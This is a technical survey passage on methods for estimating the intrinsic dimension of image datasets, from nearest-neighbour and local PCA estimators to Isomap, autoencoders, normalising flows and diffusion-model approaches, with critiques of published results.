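The value at a plateau estimates how many directions the data vary in at that scale. The smaller variation may be noise, or it may be a real property of the objects, like the random heights in Hein and Audibert's strip. A stable value can also be an average over several manifolds with different dimensions, and it can be wrong. Facco and colleagues found a plateau at 3.5 for pictures of a sculpted face in which three controls vary.

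In high dimensions, a plateau also covers a very narrow range of distances. Under the model, the distance to the k-th neighbour is proportional to (k/n)^(1/d). The 512th neighbour is therefore about 23 times as far away as the first at d = 2, but only 1.37 times as far at d = 20. For handwritten 2s from MNIST, Facco and colleagues report a plateau at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images. If the dimension is 13.4, reducing the subset from 500 images to 300 increases the distances between neighbours by only 4%, so the plateau is weak evidence that the estimate doesn't depend on scale.

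### How the assumptions fail for images

The derivations assume that the images are independent samples, that their density is locally constant and that the manifold is locally flat. In practice, researchers also assume that the Euclidean distance between two images' pixel values is a suitable measure of how far apart the images are.

Video frames are not independent. If an object moves steadily, the previous and next frames are almost equally far from the current one. The ratio of the two distances is then close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0, so TwoNN can return an arbitrarily high dimension. Using more neighbours reduces the error, but for evenly spaced points on a line the uncorrected MLE formula still gives about 1.4 instead of 1 at k = 10.

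Levina and Bickel estimated a dimension of 3.1 for 481 frames of a hand rotating along a one-dimensional path, although such a curve has dimension 1. They call the estimate reasonable because representing all the poses takes several basis images, such as the front, back and profile. The number of basis images, however, is the dimension of the flat space needed to contain the curve. Even spacing between frames cannot explain an estimate as high as 3.1, so camera noise and the bending of the curve are more likely causes.

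Near-duplicates have the opposite effect. When d = 20, the logarithm of r_2/r_1 averages 0.05. If one image in a hundred has a near-copy 100 times closer than its next neighbour, the log ratio for that image is 4.6, which raises the average to 0.096 and lowers the maximum-likelihood estimate to about 10.5. Discarding the largest 10% of ratios would remove these cases, as would deleting the copies beforehand.

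Photographs are also unlikely to have a constant density, because people photograph some subjects and views far more often than others. At the centre of a dense cluster, more of the neighbours are close to x than the model predicts, so the log ratios are larger and the estimate is too low. At an image in a sparse region beside a cluster, the estimate can be too high. TwoNN is less sensitive to uneven density than methods that use larger neighbourhoods, but in a small collection even the second neighbour may be quite a different picture.

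*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* describes two ways the flatness assumption fails. The tangent space fits less well further from x, and points that are close in the ambient space can be far apart along the manifold. For pictures with sharp edges, the first problem begins at shifts of about one pixel. If a white square with sides of L pixels slides sideways by s pixels on a black background, where s is a whole number smaller than L, then 2Ls pixels switch between black and white, and the Euclidean distance between the pictures is √(2Ls). The square has to move four times as far to double this distance, so the number of pictures within distance r grows as r², and a neighbour estimator gives a dimension of about 2 for this one-dimensional motion. Letting the square also move up and down raises the estimate to about 4. With anti-aliasing, the distance is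 proportional to the shift for movements smaller than a pixel, so an accurate estimate needs a sample dense enough that neighbours differ by a shift of less than one pixel.

Pixel distance also gives most weight to changes that affect many pixels. Brightening all 4,096 pixels of a small grey picture by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it by 3.2. Turning ten pixels from black to white moves it about as far, although that could add an eye to a face. The choice of distance does not matter in the limit of a large sample, since Levina and Bickel's derivation allows the map from the underlying variables to the data to stretch distances smoothly. But it does affect estimates from finite samples. Facco and colleagues analysed 9,512 configurations of an RNA molecule with two common measures of distance and got dimensions of about 9.5 and 8.5.

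### A universal estimator

Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, propose a method called L2N2. In its simplest version it uses the same ratio as TwoNN, but averages

−log log(r_2/r_1)

over all the points. Under the Poisson model, log(r_2/r_1) equals E/d, where E is an exponential random variable with mean 1. The statistic therefore equals log d − log E. The mean of −log E is Euler's constant, about 0.577, so the average approaches log d + 0.577. Subtracting 0.577 and exponentiating gives d.

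Ong and colleagues prove that this limit is universal, meaning it does not depend on the manifold's shape or the distribution of points on it. The theorem requires independent samples from a single manifold with a continuously varying tangent space, and a density that stays between two positive constants. As the sample grows, the neighbourhood of each point looks more and more like a Poisson process with a constant rate, and the ratio of distances does not depend on that rate.

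Older estimators have similar guarantees. Ong and colleagues note that the MLE estimator is universal in the same sense, and Schulte and Rügamer show that MLE and TwoNN both estimate the pointwise dimension. None of these results gives the number of images needed for a given accuracy. Noise also remains a problem, because a consistent estimator approaches D when every pixel contains independent noise.

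Convergence is slow in high dimensions. Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the average statistic to log d, using Gaussian samples of dimension 10 to 40. The slope should be 1 in the limit, but it was 0.81 with 50,000 points and 0.85 with 500,000. Based on the line for 50,000 points, simply subtracting 0.577 would give an estimate of about 31.5 for a true dimension of 40. L2N2 corrects for this by replacing the theoretical line with the one fitted for the relevant sample size.

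This correction depends on the distribution, even though the limit does not. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating on another distribution may change the constants, and say they chose the Gaussian because it consistently gave the best results. The user also has to choose a range of dimensions for the calibration, so a rough idea of d helps. Levina and Bickel rejected calibration in 2004 because the bias depends on the sampling distribution. Their objection still applies to photographs, whose distribution is unknown.

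L2N2 had the lowest average error of the methods tested on a standard benchmark of 24 artificial manifolds with dimensions from 1 to 70. The table gives the average percentage error for the neighbour methods discussed here.

| Estimator | 625 points | 1,250 points | 2,500 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2N2 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| TwoNN | 13.5 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Gride | 13.9 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
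| MLE | 22.3 | 20.3 | 16.0 | 11.7 |

The figures for the other methods come from Binnie and colleagues, who chose each method's settings to suit the benchmark. L2N2 did not have that advantage, although its calibration range of 1 to 20 covers 21 of the 24 manifolds. With 5,000 points, rounding its estimates to whole numbers reduced its error to 5.5%. Its lead over TwoNN is only about one percentage point. No manifold in the benchmark has more than 96 ambient dimensions, far fewer than even a small image has.

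Ong and colleagues also tested the estimators on 2,500 points from spheres of dimension 10 to 40. L2N2 recovered the true dimension accurately, while TwoNN, Gride and the MLE estimator underestimated it, by more as the dimension rose. Ong and colleagues suggest that the MLE estimator does worse because it averages reciprocals of log ratios, which become very large when a log ratio is small, whereas the logarithm in L2N2 grows slowly. That may explain part of L2N2's advantage over the MLE estimator, but not its advantage over TwoNN, which does not average reciprocals. If the Poisson model held exactly, L2N2 without calibration would have a standard error about 28% larger than the maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN, so its accuracy on the spheres probably comes mainly from the calibration.

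For a six-dimensional sphere in an 11-dimensional space, with noise of standard deviation 0.01, Ong and colleagues report a dimension estimate of 6.16 for L2N2 and quote 8.58 for TwoNN from Binnie and colleagues. The two methods start from the same ratios, so they should give similar answers on the same data. With 2,500 points on a sphere of radius 1, neighbours are typically about 0.4 apart, so noise of 0.01 should hardly affect either method. The gap probably comes from a difference between the two experiments, so it is not good evidence that L2N2 resists noise better than TwoNN.

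## Estimating dimension from local flat fits and nonlinear dimensionality reduction

Neighbour distances can show how many directions a set of images varies in, but not which ones. Some other methods look for the directions by fitting a flat space to each small neighbourhood. Others flatten the whole manifold and count the coordinates the flattened version needs.

### Local principal component analysis

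Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most. It computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along one of these directions. Local PCA does this for an image and its k nearest neighbours, counts the large eigenvalues, and averages the count over many images.

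If the neighbours evenly fill a flat d-dimensional ball of radius r, their covariance has an eigenvalue of r²/(d + 2) in each of the d tangent directions and zero in every normal direction. An image and its k neighbours span at most k directions, so the estimated dimension can never exceed k.

In real data the remaining eigenvalues are small but not zero, so the analyst needs a cut-off. A common rule, which *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* traces to Fukunaga and Olsen in 1971, counts the eigenvalues above 5% of the largest. This works well for a spectrum such as 1.00, 0.92, 0.85, 0.02, 0.01, where any cut-off between 2% and 85% gives a dimension of 3. Now suppose that each eigenvalue is 0.7 times the one before:

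1.00, 0.70, 0.49, 0.34, 0.24, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, …

The count is 5 with a cut-off of 20%, 7 with 10%, 9 with 5% and 13 with 1%. The spectrum has no gap that would justify choosing one of these counts over the others.

Some analysts instead keep enough directions to account for a fixed share of the total variance. *Estimating degrees of freedom in motor systems* applied this rule, using ordinary PCA, to points from a 54-dimensional box with equal sides, and estimated 42 dimensions with a share of 80% and 48 with 90%. Lim, Nanda and Oberhauser avoid cut-offs by choosing the dimension d for which the spectrum of a flat d-dimensional ball is closest to the observed one.

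### How curvature raises the count

On a surface of curvature κ, the edge of a neighbourhood of radius r lies about κr²/2 from the tangent space, which adds variance in normal directions. For points spread evenly along a curve, the variance is r²/3 in the tangent direction and about κ²r⁴/45 in the normal direction, a ratio of κ²r²/15. This ratio passes 5% when r is about 0.87 times the radius of curvature, and local PCA with a 5% threshold then counts two dimensions for a curve.

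On a manifold of higher dimension d, the bulge can spread over many normal directions. Its height depends on products of pairs of tangent coordinates, and there are d(d + 1)/2 such products. Bending can therefore add as many as 6 eigenvalues when d = 3 and 55 when d = 10.

The effect of curvature on a dimension estimate depends on the size of the neighbourhood relative to the bending. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* varied the radius of a five-dimensional sphere from 0.01 to 100 and found almost no effect on any estimator, because 100 neighbours out of 1,000 points cover the same share of the sphere at any radius. On a wavy three-dimensional surface in six-dimensional space, local PCA estimated a dimension of 5.83 with 500 points. The estimate fell to 3.11 with 2,000 points because the neighbours were closer together.

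### Correcting for curvature

Bending also reduces the tangent eigenvalues, since a neighbour that has moved partly in a normal direction has moved less far along the tangent space. Gilbert and O'Neill (2023), in *CA-PCA*, calculate how much variance a curved patch loses in this way and add it back. Their method, curvature-adjusted PCA, divides the eigenvalues by r² and then scores each candidate dimension d:

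1. Add up all the eigenvalues except the d largest, and call the sum T.
2. Add (3d + 4)T / (d(d + 4)) to each of the d largest.
3. Subtract 1/(d + 2), the flat-ball value, from each adjusted eigenvalue, and take the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
4. Add a penalty of 2T.

The estimate is the d with the lowest score. The penalty keeps the method from treating real dimensions as bending. Gilbert and O'Neill give the example of a sample from a flat plane whose eigenvalues happen to be 0.21 and 0.15. Without the penalty, d = 1 scores 0.087 and d = 2 scores 0.108, so the method would choose 1. The penalty adds 0.30 to the score for d = 1.

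The size of the correction is partly guesswork. Gilbert and O'Neill assume that the manifold is equally likely to bend either way in each direction, and they double the correction because they expect the normal variance to be smaller than their formula predicts. The true variance is considerably smaller. For the parabola y = cx², their formula gives a normal variance of 2c²/9, while direct integration gives 4c²/45. If we use the exact variance and keep their other assumptions, the doubled correction is right at d = 2 but almost twice as large as it should be when d is high.

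CA-PCA still improves on local PCA in many tests. On the wavy surface with 500 points, it estimated a dimension of 3.24, while local PCA estimated 5.83. Gilbert and O'Neill also used 200 pictures of a model aeroplane turning about one axis, which form a one-dimensional set. With more than 13 neighbours, the estimate from Lim and colleagues' rule rose steeply, while the CA-PCA estimate stayed between 1 and about 2.

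The correction fails when the neighbourhood is too large for second-order polynomials to describe. As Gilbert and O'Neill bent a two-dimensional surface more, CA-PCA stayed accurate for longer than the uncorrected rule but eventually underestimated the dimension. CA-PCA also did worse than the uncorrected rule on very small samples, and it did not recover the dimension of 10,000 pictures of the aeroplane turned in every direction.

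Noise is also a problem, because it adds variance in every normal direction and CA-PCA sums all of it. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* added noise of standard deviation 0.1 to 2,000 points on a five-dimensional sphere in ten-dimensional space. CA-PCA's estimate rose from 5.00 to 9.78, local PCA's from 5.00 to 8.40, and MLE's from 4.92 to 6.22.

### Isomap

Isomap flattens the whole manifold at once. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, describe three steps:

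1. Connect each image to its K nearest neighbours, and give each connection a length equal to the pixel distance between the two images.
2. Find the shortest path through this network between every pair of images. Its length estimates the distance along the manifold.
3. Place the images in a flat p-dimensional space so that straight-line distances match the path lengths as closely as possible.

The third step uses classical multidimensional scaling, which converts the distances into inner products and takes the leading p eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as coordinates.

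To estimate the dimension, the analyst repeats the third step for p = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and computes the residual variance each time. This is 1 − R², where R is the correlation between the path lengths and the distances in the flat layout. The estimate is the elbow, the value of p after which the residual variance stops falling appreciably. For a sheet rolled into a spiral, the elbow is at 2. Ordinary PCA needs three coordinates for the same sheet because it uses straight-line distances, which cut across the gaps between the layers.

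Tenenbaum and colleagues prove that, given enough data, Isomap recovers the right dimension of a manifold that is a bent but unstretched copy of a convex region of flat space. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The amount of data needed depends on how tightly the manifold bends and how close its separate parts come.

### Where Isomap fails

A single wrong connection can change many path lengths. Suppose one turn of the paper spiral is 60 millimetres long and the layers are two millimetres apart. If the network connects two points on adjacent layers, every path that used to follow that turn can take the two-millimetre shortcut instead. A smaller K makes shortcuts less likely, but if K is too small the network breaks into pieces.

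Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, detect shortcuts from the connections around them. The two ends of an ordinary connection tend to share neighbours, whereas the neighbours at one end of a shortcut can usually reach those at the other only through the shortcut. Saidi and colleagues temporarily remove the connections that look like shortcuts, then permanently delete those whose ends are far apart in the remaining network. They report that this improves both the dimension estimates and the flattened layouts.

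Holes cause errors even when every connection is correct. In a flat sheet with a large hole, some paths have to go round the hole, so they are longer than the straight lines that Isomap tries to match to them. A closed loop is an extreme case. It has dimension 1, but for points spread evenly around it, the residual variance is 0.57 with one coordinate and 0.04 with two, so the elbow is at 2. The heart pictures contain such a loop because of the angle, so Isomap would tend to use five coordinates for that four-dimensional set.

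Intrinsic curvature, the kind that scalar curvature measures, also rules out an exact flat layout. On a sphere of radius 1, two opposite points on the equator are π apart. The north pole is π/2 from both, and so is a point on the equator halfway between them. In flat space, only the midpoint of a line of length π is π/2 from both ends, so the pole and the halfway point would have to coincide, but on the sphere they are π/2 apart. Robinett, Madejski and colleagues (2025) note in *Atlas-based Manifold Representations for Interpretable Riemannian Machine Learning* that extra output dimensions cannot remove this obstacle. The residual variance therefore never reaches zero on a sphere, and the elbow may not be at the true dimension.

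The elbow can also move with noise and scale. In *Estimating degrees of freedom in motor systems*, Isomap gave a dimension of 1 for a clean curve and 2 for the same curve with noise. With larger neighbourhoods, it gave 2 for both.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer, the bottleneck. Its encoder turns an image into m numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. To estimate the dimension, the analyst trains a network for each bottleneck width m and plots the reconstruction error against m. On a d-dimensional manifold, the error should fall until m reaches d and then level off. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best network is equivalent to PCA, so curved manifolds require nonlinear networks.

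The elbow depends on the network as well as the data. A small decoder may not bend its output enough to follow the manifold, so extra numbers keep helping after m exceeds d. A very flexible decoder can fit a single curve that passes close to every training image, which makes one number look sufficient. Measuring the error on images held back from training reveals much of this overfitting. Training can also end in a poor solution at one width and a good one at the next, which produces a false elbow. Even with a perfect network, a direction that changes only a few pixels contributes little to the error and is easy to miss.

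Loops are a problem for autoencoders too. A continuous encoder with one output must assign the same number to some pair of opposite points on a loop, and the decoder can rebuild only one of those two images correctly. The heart pictures avoid this problem because their size also varies. An autoencoder can store angle and size together as a position in a flat ring, so four numbers are enough to encode each image in the set.

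### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE and UMAP are popular methods for plotting data. They arrange points so that images with similar pixel values stay close together. The user sets the number of output coordinates, usually two, and gets that many whatever the data's dimension. Gilbert and O'Neill accordingly list the intrinsic dimension among t-SNE's inputs.

Running t-SNE with several output dimensions would not reliably estimate the intrinsic dimension. t-SNE measures closeness with different functions in the original and output spaces, so its error doesn't vanish even for points that already lie on a flat plane. Robinett and colleagues add that both methods can greatly distort the shape of the data, including which parts are connected.

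### The Isomap face images

Tenenbaum and colleagues tested Isomap on the 698 pictures of a sculpted face, which vary in left-right pose, up-down pose and light direction. With K = 6, the elbow was at three dimensions. The three coordinates also correlated with those controls at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92 respectively, which is much stronger evidence than the elbow alone.

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* reports the following estimates for the same pictures.

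| Estimator | What it uses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | Distances to two neighbours | 3.49 |
| MLE | Distances to k neighbours | 4.34 |
| Local PCA | Eigenvalues above 5% of the largest | 10.05 |
| CA-PCA | Whole spectrum, corrected for curvature | 25.71 |

This spread must come largely from how the faces are arranged in pixel space, since a shortage of pictures cannot explain it alone. When Gilbert and O'Neill drew 698 points from a flat three-dimensional cube, the MLE estimator and the uncorrected PCA rule gave slightly less than 3, and CA-PCA gave almost exactly 3.

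Neighbourhood size is one likely cause. Unless the program allows estimates larger than the neighbourhood size k, an average CA-PCA estimate of 25.71 requires neighbourhoods of about 26 pictures or more, while TwoNN uses only two. If the three controls vary evenly, the nearest 26 of 698 pictures span about 40% of each control's range. Over that range, the outline of the face and the edges of shadows probably move by several pixels.

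Moving edges produce a spectrum with a long tail. Since pixel distance grows only with the square root of a sharp edge's shift, a steady slide gives eigenvalues in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Four of them exceed 5% of the largest, so local PCA gives a dimension of 4 for a one-dimensional motion. Three independent motions of equal strength would give 12. Faces also have soft shading, so 12 is only a rough guide, but it shows local PCA could reach 10.05 without any noise.

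CA-PCA does even worse on the same spectrum. For a single sliding edge, its score is 0.31 at d = 1, 0.29 at d = 2 and 0.25 at d = 20. Lower scores are better, so it ranks 20 dimensions above the correct answer. The correction assumes a smooth bulge, which leaves little variance outside the leading directions. When the spectrum has a long tail, the penalty raises the score at small values of d. The survey gives a similar explanation, that many small eigenvalues add up when the ambient dimension is high.

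Distance-based estimators are less affected, because a sliding edge only doubles their estimate. They would give about 6 for three sharp-edged motions and about 3 for three smooth ones, and the TwoNN and MLE results fall between these values.

Results on smaller pictures support this account. *Local Linear Regression on Manifolds and its Geometric Interpretation* (2012) resized the same faces and repeated the MLE estimate on 200 random subsets of 688 pictures. The estimate was always 3 when the pictures were 7, 14 or 21 pixels wide, and 4 when they were 28 pixels wide. Shrinking blurs edges and makes them move by fewer pixels, but it also reduces any noise relative to the differences between poses, so the experiment does not fully separate the two causes.

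CA-PCA's result is the least settled. Gilbert and O'Neill ran it on the same 698 faces and considered it a success, although they give the estimates only as a graph against k. To check that the method does not simply return low values for images, they also ran it on 698 pictures of random pixels, where its estimates agreed with those of uncorrected PCA. The survey used its own implementation and chose k automatically, and either could explain why its result differs from theirs.

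The survey nevertheless recommends CA-PCA and TwoNN as defaults, mainly because they are accurate on artificial manifolds. That advice is hard to apply to images. For 6,742 handwritten 1s from MNIST, whose dimension the survey puts between 8 and 11, TwoNN gave 12.98 and CA-PCA gave 84.66.

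## Estimating dimension with normalising flows and diffusion models

Methods based on neighbour distances or local flat fits use only the images close to a given image, whereas a generative network learns from the whole collection. A network that has learned how the images are distributed must contain some information about the directions in which they vary, and several methods try to estimate the dimension from that information.

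### How a flow assigns a density

A normalising flow is an invertible neural network that turns D random numbers, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, into an image with D pixel values. Running the network backwards turns an image x into its list of numbers u. The density at x is

log p(x) = log (Gaussian density at u) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the backward map at x. Its determinant measures how much the backward map expands volume near x. If a small region around x expands to twice its size, it receives twice as much of the Gaussian's probability, and the density at x doubles. Training adjusts the network to make the average log density of the training images as high as possible.

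If the data are Gaussian with standard deviation σ_i in direction i, the backward map stretches that direction by a factor of 1/σ_i. On a d-dimensional surface, σ_i is zero in every normal direction, so the stretch would have to be infinite. A flow can't achieve that, because it spreads D-dimensional noise over a D-dimensional region, while the surface has no volume. Training on images that lie exactly on a surface therefore increases the stretch without limit, and Horvat and Pfister, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimensionality using Normalizing Flows*, note that this makes the computation numerically unstable. The usual remedy is to add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value before training, so that the images spread out in all D directions and have an ordinary density.

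### LIDL

The density on the surface changes with the amount of noise added, and the rate of change gives the dimension. *LIDL* (Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues, 2022) uses this rate to estimate dimension.

Let δ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The density of the noisy data at a point x on the manifold is an average of Gaussian densities centred on the nearby clean images. Each Gaussian splits into a tangent factor and a normal factor. When δ is small, averaging the tangent factors just gives p(x), the density of clean images along the manifold. The nearby images all lie close to the tangent space, so the normal factors are all near their peak value, (2πδ²)^(−(D − d)/2). The noisy density is therefore

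ρ_δ(x) ≈ p(x) (2πδ²)^(−(D − d)/2)

and taking logarithms gives

log ρ_δ(x) ≈ (d − D) log δ + constant

In a plane, for example, doubling a small amount of noise leaves the density unchanged in the middle of a filled square, halves it in the middle of a line and quarters it at an isolated point.

To apply LIDL, the analyst chooses several noise levels δ and, for each one, trains a flow on a copy of the data with that much noise added. Each flow gives a log density for the image x. A straight line fitted to these log densities against log δ has a slope of about d − D, so adding D to the slope gives an estimate of d.

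Small errors in the slope cause large relative errors in d, because d is a small difference between two large numbers. A 32-by-32 colour picture has D = 3,072. If d = 30, the slope is −3,042, and a 1% error in the slope shifts the estimate by about 30, to roughly 0 or 60. Raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.1 should lower the log density by about 7,000, and each error of 2.3 in that difference shifts the estimate by one dimension. An error in the log density that is the same at every noise level doesn't affect the estimate, because it leaves the slope unchanged.

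Tempczyk and colleagues found that LIDL's errors were below 0.0001 on simple shapes and on Gaussians of 10 to 4,000 dimensions when they computed exact densities by numerical integration. When they used flows trained on 10,000 points, almost all the estimates for uniform and Gaussian distributions of up to 4,000 dimensions were within 5% of the truth. Later tests by other groups were less favourable. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) tested LIDL with eight flows per dataset, using a faster type of flow than the original. The average error was about 120 on a mixture of flat pieces with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in an 800-dimensional space. Horvat and Pfister found LIDL accurate on high-dimensional spheres with 10,000 training points, but with 1,000 points its estimate for a 200-dimensional sphere was much too low.

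The noise level δ also sets the scale at which LIDL measures dimension, as the neighbourhood size does for other estimators. LIDL ignores directions in which the data vary much less than δ. This helps when those directions are measurement noise, and Tempczyk and colleagues suggest making δ at least ten times the noise to be ignored. If δ is too large, LIDL also ignores real directions. On a circle of radius 1, the estimate was close to 1 for δ up to about 0.2. As δ increased further, the estimate became too high and then fell towards 0. In Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, LIDL estimated a dimension of about 0 for a whole cluster of dark garments when δ was above 0.1 on a brightness scale of length 1.

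### Singular values that respond to noise

Horvat and Pfister also train flows at several noise levels, but they examine the matrix J(x) instead of the density. Its singular values are the factors by which the backward map stretches different directions. For Gaussian data with added noise δ, they are

1 / √(σ_i² + δ²)

In a normal direction, σ_i is close to zero, so the singular value starts to fall as soon as the added noise exceeds the noise already in the data. In a tangent direction, the singular value barely changes until δ approaches σ_i. The method fits this curve to each of the D singular values to find the noise level at which it starts to fall, then estimates d as the number of singular values that start to fall late. The flow's densities only need to be accurate enough to show which singular values fall first.

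Pixel values are bounded, so too much noise destroys the image. For pictures with values from 0 to 255, Horvat and Pfister count a direction as tangent if its onset is above 173, the noise level at which half the pixel values would hit 0 or 255. With this threshold, three flows are enough. They tested this on faces from StyleGAN2, a network that generates pictures from 512 numbers, reduced to 64 by 64 colour pixels (D = 12,288). The estimates, averaged over 50 images, were 4.06 for a set in which only 2 of the 512 numbers varied and 62.24 for a set in which 64 did. LIDL's estimates on these pictures were inconsistent, changing greatly with the range of noise levels.

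The first result is about twice the true value, since varying two numbers cannot produce more than two dimensions. The second is harder to judge because 64 is only an upper limit, since some of the 64 numbers may hardly affect the picture. The threshold also matters. If we apply the Gaussian formula, a standard deviation of 173 along one direction is equivalent to a change of about 1.6 grey levels in each of the 12,288 values, and a real direction of change weaker than this would not count. Horvat and Pfister acknowledge that the estimate is sensitive to the threshold, the number of flows and the number of images averaged.

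They also estimated a dimension of 130 for CelebA-HQ, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, and retrained a generative model with 130 internal numbers instead of the 512 its designers had chosen. The retrained model's quality score was 36.9, compared with 34.1 for the original (lower is better). So 130 numbers are nearly as good as 512 for this model, but fewer might have done as well.

### Counting directions with scores

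A diffusion model is a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images at many noise levels, so one model can replace the separate flows. Its output gives the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images:

score at y = (average clean image that could have produced y − y) / δ²

When y is close to the manifold and δ is small, the average clean image is close to the nearest point on the manifold. The score therefore points from y straight back to the surface, along a normal direction. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, prove that the angle between the score and this direction shrinks to zero as the noise does. Their method has four steps:

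1. Make 4D noisy copies of an image x, all with the same small δ.
2. Compute the score at each copy and collect the scores as the columns of a matrix.
3. Find the matrix's singular values and sort them from largest to smallest. Ideally D − d are large, one for each normal direction, and d are close to zero.
4. Cut the list at the largest drop, and count the values below it.

They repeat this for many images and keep the highest estimate, because uneven sampling and imperfect scores tend to hide tangent directions.

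The method was tested on synthetic images generated from 10, 20 and 100 parameters. It estimated dimensions of 11, 22 and 100 for images of squares, which lie in a flat subspace, and 12, 21 and 98 for images of blurred blobs, which don't lie in one. A version of PCA gave an estimate of 985 for the 100-dimensional blob images.

Cutting at the largest drop is unreliable. On a 10-dimensional set in 100 dimensions, Kamkari and colleagues got an average estimate of 40 with this rule. They noticed that the first few singular values can be far larger than the rest, which puts the largest drop in the wrong place. When they instead chose a cut-off from a range over which the count stayed constant, the same scores gave an estimate of exactly 10.

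The method also takes a lot of computation. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, it must compute 12,288 scores and the singular values of a 3,072 by 12,288 matrix.

### FLIPD

LIDL estimates a slope from several noise levels, but a diffusion model's score gives the slope at a single level. Kamkari and colleagues call the resulting estimator FLIPD. Adding Gaussian noise spreads a density out in the same way that heat spreads through a solid. If Δ denotes the sum of second derivatives over all D coordinates, the density changes at the rate

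∂ρ / ∂(log δ) = δ² Δρ

Dividing both sides by ρ gives the slope that LIDL looks for. Writing s for the score, the gradient of log ρ, turns the right side into an expression that needs only the score and its derivatives:

∂(log ρ) / ∂(log δ) = δ² (div s + |s|²)

Here div s is the sum of the derivatives of each component of the score with respect to its own coordinate. Adding D gives the estimate:

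d ≈ D + δ² (div s + |s|²)

On a flat manifold with constant density, the score at x is zero. At a small displacement from the surface in a normal direction, the score is −1/δ² times the displacement, so each of the D − d normal directions contributes −1/δ² to div s. The formula therefore gives D − (D − d) = d. Many diffusion models also shrink the image as they add noise, and the same formula applies after rescaling.

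Computing div s exactly takes D backward passes through the network, but averaging over a few random directions approximates it. With 50 directions, Kamkari and colleagues needed 0.13 seconds for a small colour image, while the score-rank method took 10.8 seconds.

LIDL's theorem does not quite justify this shortcut. Tempczyk and colleagues proved that log ρ differs from (d − D) log δ by a bounded amount, but that difference can still vary enough to make the slope at any one noise level inaccurate. Kamkari and colleagues proved that the slope has the right limit, but their proof covers only flat manifolds. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) extended the proof to smooth curved manifolds, and to unions of manifolds of different dimensions separated by a minimum distance. The extended proof assumes that the density is continuous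 and positive at x, and that the average squared distance from x along the manifold is finite.

They also proved the same result for noise spread evenly over a ball. In that form, the log probability of a small ball around x changes with the log of its radius at a rate that tends to d, which ties the method to the definition of pointwise dimension. Both results hold in the limit of vanishing noise, and FLIPD also needs a perfect score. Neither condition is met in practice, and the theorem does not specify how small δ has to be.

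### The denoising loss

One can also estimate the dimension from a diffusion model's training error. In one common form of training, the network takes a noisy image x + δε as input and predicts ε, a list of D standard Gaussian numbers. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, summed over all coordinates.

Noise in a normal direction moves the image off the manifold, so a perfect network can predict it exactly. Noise in a tangent direction moves the image to another place on the manifold, where a clean image could equally well have been, so the network can do no better than predict zero. Its expected squared error in each tangent direction is the variance of the noise, which is 1. Summing over all directions gives a loss of d.

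Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, prove that for small δ the average loss cannot be lower than d, and that a perfect network achieves this value if the data have no noise of their own. If the data already vary by τ in each normal direction, the limit rises to

d + (D − d) τ² / (τ² + δ²)

With D = 3,072, d = 30 and τ a tenth of δ, the second term is 30, which doubles the estimate. The error in LIDL and FLIPD is about twice as large at a typical image, because the image itself also lies off the surface, so they would give about 90. The rule of making δ ten times the noise is therefore too weak when D is large and d is small.

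The loss needs no derivatives of the network, so it takes less memory than FLIPD. Yeats and colleagues compared the two on five artificial manifolds of 16 to 128 dimensions, with 2,000 training points each. With a transformer, the average error at the best of three noise levels was 3.2 for the loss and 4.3 for FLIPD. With a simpler fully connected network, the errors rose to 7.5 and 8.4. On a 32-dimensional torus, the estimate from the loss was off by 4.2 dimensions with the transformer and by 28.8 with the simpler network.

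### Filtering the Hessian spectrum

FLIPD adds up contributions from all D directions, so small errors in the many normal directions can outweigh the contributions from the few tangent ones. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) counts directions instead.

The Hessian here is the matrix of second derivatives of −log ρ, which one obtains by differentiating the score. Its eigenvalues λ are close to 1/δ² in normal directions and much smaller in tangent directions. Osada passes each eigenvalue through the filter

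f(λ) = 1 / (1 + (δ²|λ| / 0.1)⁴)

and adds up the results. A tangent direction contributes about 1 and a normal direction about 0.0001. With D = 3,072 and d = 30, all the normal directions together add only 0.3. If the network makes every normal eigenvalue 1% too small, the filtered sum hardly changes, while FLIPD's estimate rises by 30.

Finding all D eigenvalues would be slow, so Osada approximates the filtered sum with 8 random directions and 5 steps of a standard algorithm for each, which takes 40 Hessian-vector products in total. The main tests used mixtures of three separate pieces with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in a 1,024-dimensional space, and 500,000 training points. The table gives the average error, measured in dimensions.

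| Method | Flat pieces | Curved pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian filtering | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Local PCA | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| FLIPD | 86.0 | 373.8 |
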